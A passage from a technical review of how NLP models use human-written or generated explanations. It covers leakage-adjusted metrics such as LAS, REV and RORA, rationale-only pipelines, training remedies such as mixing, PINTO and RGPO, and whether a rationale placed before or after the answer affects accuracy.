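Human explanations scored 14.73 on CoS-E v1.0 and 4.31 on e-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues found unadjusted gains of about 21 and 8 points on the same datasets. Hase and colleagues' simulator classed about 85% of CoS-E explanations and 97% of e-SNLI explanations as leaking. The CoS-E figure is probably a little high, because a lucky guess also counts as a leak. If the simulator guessed among the three options whenever an explanation gave no information, the real share would be closer to 78%.

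With a leakage rate of 97%, about 300 of nearly 10,000 explanations determine half of the e-SNLI score, which makes it fragile. When Hase and colleagues retrained their models with two other random seeds, the score for human explanations was 1.68 and 5.34. With a different simulator, RoBERTa-Large, it was −1.09. The CoS-E score varied much less, from 14.73 to 16.16.

The non-leaking group also includes unhelpful explanations. One question asks when people buy more products, and the right option is "economic boom". The human explanation is "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options. It counts as non-leaking because the simulator couldn't get the right answer from it, and it lowers LAS because the simulator had been right before reading it.

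If every explanation leaks, n₀ is zero, so computing LAS₀ requires dividing by zero and LAS is undefined. Jiang and colleagues had this problem when they tested explanations that all ended by stating the answer.

### Comparing an explanation with an empty one

In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) take a different approach. They compare each explanation with a "vacuous" one, which combines the question and answer into a sentence and adds nothing. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is

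REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b),

where y is the answer, r is the explanation and b is the vacuous sentence. The models g and g′ are two T5-Large networks, one trained with both texts and the other with only the vacuous sentence. A positive score means that the explanation supports the answer with something new. A vacuous explanation scores about zero, and one that points elsewhere scores below zero.

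Human explanations scored 1.39 on QuaRTz, 0.79 on ECQA, 0.24 on CoS-E and 0.08 on e-SNLI. QuaRTz's statements never give away the answer, so its top score counts in REV's favour. Chen and colleagues attribute the e-SNLI score to explanations that follow a template, such as "A implies B". Another reason may be that the score can't exceed −log g′(y | b), and in e-SNLI the vacuous sentence b already reveals the label through words like "indicates". If g′ gives the label a probability near 1, even an excellent explanation will score near zero.

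Jiang and colleagues make a similar criticism. They add that g and g′ never see the question in its original form, whereas a person judging an explanation would. In their experiment, a text that only restated the question got a high REV score of 0.436.

REV also gives high scores to explanations that argue well for wrong answers. Chen and colleagues used it to score explanations that the large language models GPT-3 and LaMDA wrote before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their explanations had similar average scores, 0.92 and 0.99. For both models, explanations scored about the same whether the answer was right or wrong. REV therefore can't tell us whether to trust an answer, and Chen and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside accuracy.

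### Removing the leak with RORA

Jiang and colleagues' RORA score tries to measure what would remain of an explanation without its leaking parts. If R is the explanation and R_L is the part that leaks, the target is

S(R) = I_V(R \ R_L → Y | X),

the information that the rest of the explanation provides about the answer Y to a reader who already has the question X.

RORA finds the words that leak the answer and rewrites them to suit other answers. It doesn't delete them, because a gap can also be a clue. For example, "not" usually follows an auxiliary verb in English, so a blank after an auxiliary verb suggests a negation. The rewritten sentence reads naturally and may point to the wrong answer, while the correct label stays the same.

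An evaluator then trains on all the versions to minimise

Σ_e [ L_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w L_e(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1,

where Φ is the evaluator, L_e is its loss on the version rewritten to suit answer e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w scales the evaluator's outputs, making it more or less confident. The penalty is zero only if no version would benefit from a change in confidence. An evaluator that trusted the words "The answer is True" would be too confident on the versions where those words are wrong, so the penalty pushes it towards features that work equally well in every version.

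Jiang and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human-written facts are that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. Jiang and colleagues then added "The answer is True." They compared RORA with the other measures and with a version of RORA that skips the search for leaks, the rewriting and the penalty.

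| Text | Accuracy gain | LAS | REV | Unprotected score | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 13.8 points | 2.4 points | −0.038 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Facts and the answer | 40.6 points | Undefined | 0.145 | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer as a statement | 37.6 points | 13.1 points | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| Answer only | 40.6 points | Undefined | 0.147 | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Adding the answer to the facts raised the unprotected score from 0.121 to 0.673. That is close to the maximum, since a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions has an average loss of 0.693. The answer alone also scored 0.673, so adding the facts to it made no difference to this score. The RORA score barely changed, from 0.115 to 0.119, and RORA was the only measure that scored both texts containing the facts above both texts without them.

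RORA also ranked the explanations of four language models in the same order as human raters, with GPT-4 first and Flan-T5 last. Its agreement with the raters on individual explanations was weaker, with a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. When the penalty was too strong, with λ above 100, the evaluator began to ignore useful content as well, and scores fell towards zero.

These measures evaluate the text of an explanation, so a model can still use a high-scoring explanation badly. ECQA explanations score well on RORA, for example, but T5-Base got part of its accuracy on them from the order of the sentences.

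### Reading the answer or continuing the reasoning

Researchers now ask similar questions about the long reasoning traces of current models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* scores a trace by how much it helps a weaker model solve the same problem. The weaker model receives the first 2% of the trace, then 4%, and so on up to the whole text. The main score is its average accuracy over all these points:

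score = (1/|X|) Σ μ(x), over the percentages x in X,

where μ(x) is the weaker model's accuracy after seeing the first x% of the trace.

This score has the same weakness as a plain accuracy gain, because a trace that states the answer early would score well. The paper repeats the calculation using only the part of each trace before the correct answer appears. The ranking of the 12 models that wrote the traces stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.839 between the two versions. This suggests that differences in leakage don't drive the ranking. The correlation doesn't show how much of each model's score came from passages containing the answer, since all the scores could fall together without changing the order.

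The discount matters most when the writer of a trace has seen the answer. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, 48.7% of traces written with the answer available stated it within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 36.5% of traces written without it.

*Reasoning that Travels* separates copying from real help by giving a second model part of a reasoning trace and either making it answer immediately or letting it continue reasoning first. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, models that had to answer immediately almost always needed to see the answer, with 94.5% of their first correct responses coming at or after the point where the trace stated it. When models could continue reasoning, 88.11% of their first correct responses came before that point.

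Some of those early successes must be on problems that the second model could have solved unaided, since these models scored between about 16% and 46% on AIME without help. But the traces were the same in both conditions, so the contrast comes from what the models were allowed to do with them. The contrast was similar on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers have many parts. By the time they first got a puzzle right, models that had to answer immediately had seen 82.8% of the parts on average, while those that could continue reasoning had seen only 37.7%.

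### Systems built to depend on the explanation

Some researchers want a model's answer to depend entirely on its explanation. In a rationale-only pipeline like Camburu and colleagues', the second model can base its answer only on the explanation and the answer options. An explanation is "faithful" if it accurately describes how a model reached its output, and such pipelines are often called faithful by construction. Researchers developed them for tasks where the explanation is a passage copied from a document and people can usually answer from that passage too.

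This dependence is an advantage for anyone who has to check a system's reasons before acting on its answers. It also reverses how to interpret a test that replaces the explanation with one arguing for another option. A rationale-input model that follows the replacement is making an avoidable mistake, because it also received the question. A rationale-only pipeline is supposed to follow the replacement, and if it keeps its original answer, it must be getting that answer from something other than the explanation.

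Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that these pipelines are a poor fit for commonsense questions. The generator trains only on explanations, never directly on answers, and its mistakes carry over to the second model. On five-option CoS-E, the second model scored 53.15% when its explanations came from a self-rationalizing model, which had also trained on the answers, almost eight points higher than with the generator's explanations.

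The other main objection, illustrated by the hamburger explanation, is that people write explanations to accompany a question, so a model that sees only the explanation has a less natural task. The pipeline also needs two networks, with 440 million parameters in total, and often does worse than a single network half that size.

The best reply rests on a weakness that Wiegreffe and colleagues concede in the alternative, a self-rationalizing model. Such a model gives an answer and an explanation together, but nothing guarantees that the two are connected. A large network could learn to answer questions and to imitate human explanations as separate skills. They therefore tested T5 to see whether noise in the input harms its answers and explanations to a similar degree, and whether both depend on the same input words. T5 did well on both tests, but Wiegreffe and colleagues claim only that doing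 well is necessary for faithfulness, not that it is sufficient.

With a pipeline, we can be sure the second model used the explanation. That could justify losing some accuracy, particularly on e-SNLI, where the pipeline scored only about two points below the question-only model. The loss of about 16 points on CoS-E is much harder to justify.

But even this guarantee ensures only that the second model used the text, not that it followed the reasoning. On e-SNLI, the second model could treat "does not imply" as a sign of the neutral label and ignore the rest of the sentence. The guarantee also doesn't cover the generator, which may have favoured an option for reasons missing from the explanation. The explanation can then describe the last step accurately but leave out why the system chose its answer.

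Current reasoning models also write their reasoning before they answer, but the same network still has the question as input and may be able to answer without the written reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports an extreme case from school mathematics, in which models trained on reasoning traces swapped between unrelated problems still correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training, although they never wrote a valid trace. The paper adds that such a model may still reason usefully internally.

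*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when a model settles on an answer internally with when the answer appears in its trace. Across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks, the two times often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing after it had settled. The estimate of when a model has settled is indirect and may miss some forms of belief. Still, both papers support the case for deliberately making the answer depend on the reason, since writing the reason first does not create that dependence.

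### Explanations that a system can produce itself

Camburu and colleagues' second network depends more on explanations than any rationale-input model does, because it does not also receive a question. This dependence causes little trouble in practice, since the first network writes an explanation for every new pair of sentences.

Annotators wrote the CoS-E explanations knowing the correct answers. Someone who didn't know where adults use glue sticks would have had no reason to write "offices employ only Adults". A model that learns to rely on such sentences is relying on the annotator's knowledge of the answer, which it won't have for a new question.

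In QuaRTz, relying on the explanation is closer to proper use, because the model needs an outside fact and a system can search for it among the 400 available statements without knowing the answer. The search may return the wrong statement, but an experimenter can measure how often that happens and account for it in the system's accuracy.

A system can reasonably rely on explanations it writes itself only if the explanations used in training are about as reliable as the ones it will write later. Otherwise the model learns to rely on explanations too much, even when the same generator wrote both sets. Kunz and colleagues' GPT-2 could write an explanation for any ECQA question, but BERT did little better than chance when given these explanations, because it had learned how much to rely on explanations by training on ones whose writers knew the answer.

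## Which changes in training reduce the dependence?

The simplest change is to leave most of the training questions without an explanation, so the model learns to answer from the question and options alone. Sun and colleagues trained T5-Base this way, choosing at random which questions kept their explanations. When 5% of the questions (487 of 9,741) kept a shuffled ECQA explanation, the model scored 54.05% without an explanation at test time and 86.35% with one.

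| Training questions with an explanation | ECQA, tested without | ECQA, tested with | CoS-E, tested without | CoS-E, tested with | QuaRTz, tested without | QuaRTz, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.00% | 54.95% | 57.00% | 46.11% | 70.88% | 38.27% |
| 5% | 54.05% | 86.35% | 53.78% | 72.53% | 66.20% | 67.86% |
| 10% | 54.05% | 93.01% | 54.44% | 76.03% | 67.81% | 70.58% |
| 20% | 53.29% | 94.70% | 53.62% | 77.23% | 67.99% | 69.73% |
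| 30% | 52.85% | 95.52% | 53.12% | 77.43% | 67.13% | 71.51% |
| 100% | 38.08% | 96.56% | 48.24% | 78.46% | 64.67% | 81.51% |

On ECQA, going from 5% to 30% raised the score with explanations by nine points and lowered the score without them by about one. Going from 30% to 100% raised the score with explanations by only one more point and lowered the score without them by almost 15.

The shrinking gradients in the worked example would produce a drop like this. Once the model can follow explanations, a question with an explanation provides only about 1/27 of its original signal for learning from the question itself, while a question without one still provides the full signal. About 71% of the total signal remains when 30% of the questions have explanations, compared with about 4% when all of them do. Sun and colleagues didn't test any proportion between 30% and 100%, so it is unclear how many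 questions could have explanations before accuracy collapses.

No mixture matched the question-only score. The gap on ECQA is about three points even when 95% of the training questions are plain, though losing so few plain questions should lower the score by only a fraction of a point. The question-only score comes from one run, but Yao and colleagues got almost the same score from their own T5-Base, so it probably isn't unusually high. Perhaps learning to follow explanations interferes with learning to answer without them, since both use the same weights.

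Mixing has a worse trade-off on QuaRTz. When 30% of the training questions came with statements, T5-Base barely learned to apply them. Including statements with all the questions raised its score by ten points when statements were available at test time and lowered it by two and a half when they weren't, so a system that can look up its statements should probably be trained with them on every question.

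### Dropping part of the input at random

In Sun and colleagues' mixtures, each training question either has an explanation or doesn't. Hase and colleagues instead trained their LAS simulator with input dropout, randomly hiding the question or the explanation.

Hase and colleagues say that simulators trained without this dropout relied too heavily on explanations and, when given only the question, did worse than models trained only on questions. Sun and colleagues measured the same failure, but Hase and colleagues don't say how large it was in their simulators.

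The researchers tuned how often to hide the question or the explanation during training. On e-SNLI, inputs with both got 40% of the training weight, the question alone got 40% and the explanation alone got 20%. On CoS-E, the best setting gave half the weight to inputs with both and half to the question alone, so the question was never hidden. This is close to a 50% mixture of questions with and without explanations, except that the same question can appear both ways.

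Hiding the question instead trains the model to answer from the explanation alone, which increases the dependence. Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) tried this with generated explanations in *PINTO*. Accuracy barely changed on CommonsenseQA (59.64% with the question hidden during training, 59.48% without), but on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions it fell from 57.11% to 51.45%, little better than random guessing.

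### Taking the answer out of the explanation

Shuffling the sentences of ECQA explanations removes the position cue but does little to prepare a model for having no explanation. When every training question had an explanation, the model trained on shuffled text did better without explanations than the model trained on the original order. This reversed when only some training questions had explanations. With explanations on 5% of the questions, the model trained on the original order scored 55.45% and the model trained on shuffled text scored 54.05%. The difference is small, but the original order also did better at 10%, 20% and 30%.

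A developer could also rewrite the words that leak the answer, as RORA does. Discarding poor explanations has had disappointing results. Carton and colleagues trained a model to highlight the important words in a text, and ignored human highlights from which BERT couldn't predict the right label. Accuracy on e-SNLI fell from 90.1% to 88.8%, possibly because less training data remained. A filter like this would also keep the explanations that leak most, since those make the label easiest to predict.

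Hase and colleagues put a penalty on leakage into the training itself. One network answers a question and writes an explanation, and a simulator tries to predict that network's answer. The network's loss includes the term

L = −(1/N) Σ [α log p(ŷ | x, ê) − (1 − α) log p(ŷ | ê)],

where x is the question, ê the generated explanation, ŷ the network's answer and p the simulator's probability. The loss falls when the question and explanation together let the simulator predict the answer, and rises when the explanation alone is enough. On CoS-E they set α to 0.8, which gave the penalty a quarter of the reward's weight.

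In one setting on CoS-E, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21% with the penalty. LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08 and accuracy fell by 3.37 points, but neither change was statistically significant. Across the four settings that used the penalty, LAS improved significantly in only one, and accuracy didn't change significantly in any. Each pass through the CoS-E data took about four times as long as a pass in ordinary training. The penalty also applies only to text a model is generating, so it can't fix explanations people have already written.

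Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, use a more direct penalty. They train one model to solve mathematics problems and another to write hints for those the solver gets wrong on every attempt. The hint writer sees the reference solution and one of the failed attempts. The system rejects any hint that it catches giving away the answer or a key calculation, and scores the others partly by how much the solver relies on them:

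ρ = log π(τ | q + h) − log π(τ | q),

where τ is a correct solution, q the problem, h the hint and π the solver's probability of writing τ. If the solver would have been about as likely to write the same solution without the hint, ρ is near zero. Xia and colleagues prove that

p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ),

where p is the success rate without the hint, p_h is the rate with it, and ρ is now the average over correct solutions. If the solver succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ is 1.6, it must succeed at least 10% of the time without one. In training they divide ρ by the length of the solution, and the resulting number no longer carries this guarantee.

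They tested the solvers on six mathematics benchmarks without hints.

| Training | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| With hints, no penalty on reliance | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| With hints and the penalty | 24.6% | 44.2% |

The penalty raised each model's average by about one point or slightly more. Xia and colleagues reported each solver at its best-scoring point in training, which probably inflates all of these figures a little. The full method took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long per training step as reinforcement learning without hints.

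Hints can still leak the answer. Xia and colleagues present a hint for finding the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid as an example of conceptual guidance. The hint mentions a triangle, but it also puts the result at "just above 25", and the answer is exactly 25.

### Training on the kind of explanation the model will get

Language models have a related problem. In standard training, a model predicts each word from the correct words before it, but when it writes text after training, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes this discrepancy, which researchers call exposure bias.

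*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposes a remedy called scheduled sampling. Before each word, the model is given either the correct previous word or one it produced itself, chosen by a weighted coin flip. Early in training the coin is weighted towards the correct word, because the model's own words are still close to random. The weighting then gradually shifts towards the model's own words. Flipping the coin once for a whole sequence worked much worse, most probably because consecutive errors built up early in training.

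The same schedule could start with gold explanations and gradually replace them with generated ones. Kunz and colleagues made the switch in one step. A gradual switch would need a random choice between the gold and generated version of each explanation, which resembles the version of the schedule that worked badly for words. But if the generator has already finished training, errors shouldn't build up in the same way. This proposal is an inference from the work on words and may not carry over to explanations.

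Any such scheme can fail if the generator writes better explanations for the questions it trained on than for new ones, as may have happened to Sun and colleagues. Suppose its explanations point to the right option for 90% of training questions but 45% of new ones. In the worked example, the odds in training would favour the explanation by almost 7 to 1, so the predictor would learn to follow it and would then score 45% on new questions.

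Generating the explanations "out of fold" should avoid this. For ECQA, the procedure would be:

1. Divide the 9,741 training questions into five parts of about 1,950.
2. Train a generator on four parts and have it write explanations for the fifth.
3. Repeat this for each part, so that every explanation comes from a generator that never trained on that question.
4. Train the answering model on these explanations.
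5. Train a final generator on all five parts and use it for new questions.

The answering model would then learn from explanations that are correct about 45% of the time. Based on the worked example, we would expect it to rely on the question and score 57%. The final generator has slightly more training data than the other five, so if its explanations differ in accuracy from those used in training, they should be more accurate. These predictions are also inferences. The method requires five additional generators.

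### PINTO

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by not training their generator. They gave GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter language model, seven worked examples and had it write a separate explanation for each answer option, without telling it which option was right. Its explanations should therefore be about as reliable for training questions as for new ones. T5-Base then scored each option using the question and that option's explanation.

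PINTO adds a second training objective, which Wang and colleagues call counterfactual regularisation. They damage the explanations, either by hiding them from T5 completely or by replacing 30% of their tokens with random ones. The target answer stays the same, but T5 has to become less confident in it:

Q′ = (1 − ε) Q + ε U,

where Q puts all the probability on the right option, U spreads it evenly and ε sets the mixture. With five options and an ε of 0.5, for example, the right option's target falls from 1 to 0.6 and each wrong option's rises from 0 to 0.1. The aim is to make T5 use the explanation more, so PINTO isn't designed to make a model independent of explanations.

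| Training | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 58.68% | 58.12% | 55.85% | 35.58% |
| Generated explanations, ordinary training | 59.48% | 57.11% | 56.65% | 37.50% |
| PINTO | 61.67% | 60.87% | 58.85% | 37.82% |

OpenBookQA and QASC are multiple-choice science tests. PINTO did better than the model without explanations on all four datasets. The figures are averages of four runs.

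The middle row is more informative about dependence. When Sun and colleagues trained and tested T5-Base with generated explanations, it scored over 11 points below the question-only model. With GPT-NeoX's explanations and no special objective, T5-Base lost one point on StrategyQA and gained one or two elsewhere. The use of an untrained generator may not explain this smaller effect, because Wang and colleagues also tested a system whose generator was trained on human explanations, and it scored only about one point below the model without explanations on CommonsenseQA. Like GPT-NeoX, that generator wrote a separate explanation for each option, so no single text could commit the answering model to a wrong guess.

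To measure how much each model relied on the explanations, Wang and colleagues replaced them with ones GPT-NeoX wrote for a different, randomly chosen question paired with the original options. PINTO's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 2.62 points, compared with 0.88 for ordinary training. PINTO therefore increased the dependence, as intended, but the drop from 61.67% to 59.05% still left it slightly above the 58.68% of the model without explanations. Models trained on gold explanations lost far more when those were missing or wrong. The PINTO test replaces the explanations, so it doesn't show how PINTO would do with none.

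### Giving hints only after failure

Phan and colleagues developed RGPO, a reinforcement learning method that gradually reveals the reference solution and then withdraws it. RGPO cuts each solution into equal segments and starts with no hints. If every attempt at a problem fails, the next round reveals one more segment, and if any attempt succeeds, it hides one. With four attempts per round, the hint shrinks on average once the model has more than about a 16% chance of solving the problem in a single attempt.

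Phan and colleagues train the model on a hinted attempt only if it earns a higher reward than every unhinted attempt at the same problem. They pair the solution with the original problem and leave out the hint, arguing that training on the hinted version would teach the model to rely on hints. Xia and colleagues do train on the hinted version, because they want the model to learn from the same input that produced its solution. This makes their penalty on reliance more important. The two studies used different models and training data, so their scores don't show which approach is better.

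In Phan and colleagues' simulation, always showing the solution left the model guessing, but RGPO solved 99.5% of new hard problems without hints. Reinforcement learning that never used hints solved none. The reference solutions contained deliberate errors, and a model trained directly on them solved only 12.8%. RGPO solved about the same share when it accepted hinted attempts without checking them. With checking, it accepted an average of only 7.4 hinted solutions per run, which was enough because the same decisions recur across problems.

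The benefit was smaller on real problems. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks after RGPO, compared with 19.7% after reinforcement learning without hints. RGPO depends on a checker that rarely accepts bad reasoning. On commonsense questions with five answer options, a guess is right 20% of the time, so many accepted solutions could contain poor reasoning.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

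Mixing and dropout keep the model using the question, but the explanations still contain giveaways, so the model may follow a misleading explanation. Shuffling and rewriting remove only known cues, and a leakage penalty depends on how well the simulator detects them. Training on explanations like those the model will later receive can correct how much it relies on them, but doesn't make them more accurate. PINTO needs its 20-billion-parameter generator for every new question, and RGPO needs reference solutions for the problems its model can't yet solve.

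None of these changes gives the model the annotator's knowledge. Sun and colleagues' ECQA model had explanations for only 5% of its training questions, yet it still scored 32 points higher when a human explanation was available.

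## Does the problem disappear when the model writes the explanation itself?

A self-rationalizing model writes its own explanation along with the answer, so nobody has to supply one at inference. The answer can still depend on the explanation, but only if the model writes the explanation first.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. If q is the question, a the answer and r the rationale, the two possible orders are

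- answer first: p(a | q) × p(r | q, a)
- rationale first: p(r | q) × p(a | q, r)

When the model writes the answer before the rationale, it predicts the answer from the question alone, both in training and at inference, so removing the rationale can't change the answer. Training on rationales can still affect the answer, but only by changing the weights that produce both the answer and the rationale.

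In the second order, the answer follows the rationale. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) writes the training objective as the sum of the logarithms of the two factors, log p(r | q) + log p(a | q, r). During training, the text before the answer is always the gold rationale. At inference, it is whatever the model has just written, r̂:

p(a | q, r) in training, p(a | q, r̂) at inference.

This is the same mismatch as in a rationale-input model that trains on gold rationales and then receives generated ones. But a self-rationalizing model has to predict the rationale from the question, which a rationale-input model can neglect. To write "offices employ only Adults" for the glue-stick question, the model must first infer "offices" from the question.

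If the model follows its own rationale, it will be right about as often as the rationale is. In the worked example, a model whose rationales point to the right option 57% of the time would lose no accuracy by following them, since it would also score 57% by answering directly. Its accuracy falls only if writing a rationale makes it choose worse, and rises if writing one helps it choose better.

### Answering first

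Camburu and colleagues built an answer-first model for e-SNLI, in which a classifier predicts the label and a decoder then writes an explanation starting from that label. Label accuracy averaged 83.96% over five runs, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations. The model labeled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 were correct. A plausible reason is that the researchers chose the model's settings for label accuracy alone. The decoder had trained with the correct label and received the predicted one at test, but this difference can't account for the errors, because the two labels were the same for all 80 pairs.

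Later experiments found that training a model to explain its answers after giving them can improve the answers. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) studied distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. They trained three small models on rationales from Mistral-7B, which had seen the correct answers. They put the same rationales either before or after the answer, and also tried shuffling the words within each rationale. These are the results on CommonsenseQA.

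| Small model | No rationale | Rationale first | Answer first | Shuffled rationale first | Answer first, then shuffled rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 63.11% | 67.20% | 70.92% | 34.56% | 69.56% |
| Phi-1.5 | 67.77% | 70.83% | 72.56% | 19.37% | 72.19% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.53% | 70.61% | 72.64% | 25.80% | 71.13% |

Every model did best when it answered first, both on this dataset and on two others. The models didn't need to write a rationale at test time to get this benefit, and the rationales they trained on didn't need to be in order. Wadhwa and colleagues found that a few key words from each rationale worked as well as the whole text. The small models therefore seem to have learned which ideas connect a question to its answer, rather than how to reason through it.

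Shuffling lowered accuracy far more when the rationale came first, because the models then had to write scrambled text of their own before answering. Some of the drop probably came from models failing to answer at all. On QuaRel, where each question has two options, Gemma-2B scored 20.52%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In a related test that replaced many of the rationale's words with a mask symbol, models often kept writing mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

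*Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) compares three positions for the rationale in a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about videos. Putting the rationale before the answer made results worse. Putting it after the answer improved them more than including it in the input did. *R-Log* (2025) also puts the answer first, to save time. It trains a model for analysing computer logs to answer and then explain, but at inference it stops the model before the explanation. This made the model nearly five times as fast, with what the paper calls a tolerable loss of performance, and it still did better than an earlier model trained without reasoning.

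### Explaining as a separate task

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, kept the answer and rationale in separate outputs. Each question appears in training with one of two prefixes. After one, T5-Base has to give the answer, and after the other, it has to write a rationale. The loss adds the two tasks together:

L = L_label + λ L_rationale,

where λ sets the weight of the rationale task. Neither task has the other's output in its input, so there is no mismatch between training and inference. At inference, the model receives only the answer prefix.

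The rationales came from PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. For comparison, Hsieh and colleagues also trained T5-Base to write the rationale and then the answer as one text.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.38% | 43.58% | 62.19% | 62.63% |
| Rationale, then answer | 88.88% | 43.50% | 61.37% | 63.00% |
| Separate tasks | 89.51% | 49.58% | 63.29% | 65.50% |

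ANLI is a harder version of the e-SNLI task, with examples that people wrote to fool existing models, and SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems. Training the model to answer and to explain as separate tasks gave the best result on all four datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA was only about one point. Having the model write the rationale before the answer made almost no difference. By contrast, rationale-input models lost 12 points or more on CommonsenseQA when they had to use generated explanations. This fits the idea that a model that writes its own rationale still learns from the question.

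Treating answering and explaining as separate tasks makes the explanations less faithful. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of training on written reasoning, notes that answers and explanations are inconsistent more often with separate tasks than when the model writes its reasoning before the answer.

Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, improved newer models' accuracy without any training. They told 13 models to answer immediately and then justify the answer, and compared this with asking for the answer alone. Accuracy rose in 84.62% of the 117 combinations of model and benchmark. The models answered before writing the justification, so the instruction itself must have made the difference. Many of the gains were small, though Llama 3.3 70B improved from 19.78% to 28.73% on a school mathematics competition. On GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, four of the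 ten open models got worse.

Sin and colleagues then trained the ten open models to write justifications. The correct answer was already in the text, and the training loss excluded it. This raised accuracy above plain direct answering in 91.11% of cases. Training on explanations can evidently improve answers that don't depend on the explanation's text.

### Does explaining afterwards reduce reliance on shortcuts?

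A model that answers correctly more often might still rely on a superficial cue in the question. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether training on human rationales discourages this. They used six models with 140 to 774 million parameters, two each from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, and always put the rationale after the answer.

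They looked for words that predict the answer in the training data, such as "sleeping" in e-SNLI's inference task. In CommonsenseQA, an option containing "fountain" is unusually likely to be right. They then collected test questions where such cues point to the wrong answer. For the inference task, they also used two outside test sets designed to expose reliance on shortcuts.

Rationales helped BART and GPT-2 on the inference task when training data was limited. With more data, every model except the larger BART did worse on at least some of the tests. The results on CommonsenseQA were less consistent, but most models again relied more on cues when they trained on rationales for all 7,598 questions. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones from the same family.

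The content of the rationales mattered too. With 1,000 inference examples, rationales raised the larger BART's accuracy on the misleading questions by 2.04 points, while rationales from other examples lowered it by 2.51. On CommonsenseQA, Ross and colleagues compared different parts of the ECQA explanations, using the same model and number of examples.

| ECQA explanation after the answer | Change in accuracy | Change on misleading questions |
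|---|---|---|
| Why the right option is right | +2.2 points | +2.2 points |
| Why the right option is right and the others are wrong | −2.3 points | −1.7 points |
| Why the other options are wrong | −4.1 points | −3.7 points |

Shortening the second and third kinds to the length limit used for the first didn't remove the loss in accuracy. The full ECQA explanations raised T5-Base's accuracy to almost 98% when they were part of the input, but made BART slightly worse when it had to learn to write them.

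Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion with larger models in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI*. They trained T5-3B and the 11-billion-parameter T0 to give a label followed by "because" and an explanation. T5-3B's accuracy on the three parts of ANLI rose from 74.9% to 81.8%, from 58.9% to 72.5%, and from 57.9% to 74.8%. But on HANS, an outside test set that Ross and colleagues had also used, its accuracy fell from 46.3% to 30.3% on one part and from 38.6% to 17.1% on another.

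Model size may explain why the two studies disagree, since Ross and colleagues had already seen larger models benefit more. The amount of data probably doesn't, because Kavumba and colleagues used about 183,000 pairs, a third of e-SNLI, and Ross and colleagues found harm at only 100,000.

Kavumba and colleagues also tested T0 with only the second sentence of each pair, so any score above 33.3% has to come from superficial cues. The model that gave only labels scored 63.7%, and the model that also explained them scored 33.1%. They conclude that explaining stops a model from using such cues. That may be right, but a model that performed poorly because the first sentence was missing would also score about 33%.

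### Writing the rationale first

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, compared both orders. A chain of thought is a rationale that a model writes before giving its answer. They tested on ScienceQA, a set of about 21,000 multiple-choice science questions, many with pictures. They used a version of T5 with about 200 million parameters, which at first could read only the text.

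| What the system writes | What it receives besides the question text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | – | 81.63% |
| Rationale, then answer | – | 69.32% |
| Answer, then rationale | – | 69.68% |
| Rationale, then answer from a second network | – | 78.57% |
| Rationale, then answer from a second network | Image captions | 79.37% |
| Answer | Image features | 82.62% |
| Rationale, then answer from a second network | Image features | 85.31% |

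Writing the rationale first lowered accuracy by 12 points. The outputs were always shorter than the length limit, so the model hadn't run out of space before answering. But accuracy fell just as much when the model answered first, and a misleading rationale can't explain that drop, because the model had already answered. The long rationales may have dominated the training loss and left the answer with too little weight. However, *Learn to Explain* (2022), which introduced the ScienceQA dataset, reports that a similar model gained 3.99% from learning to explain its answers.

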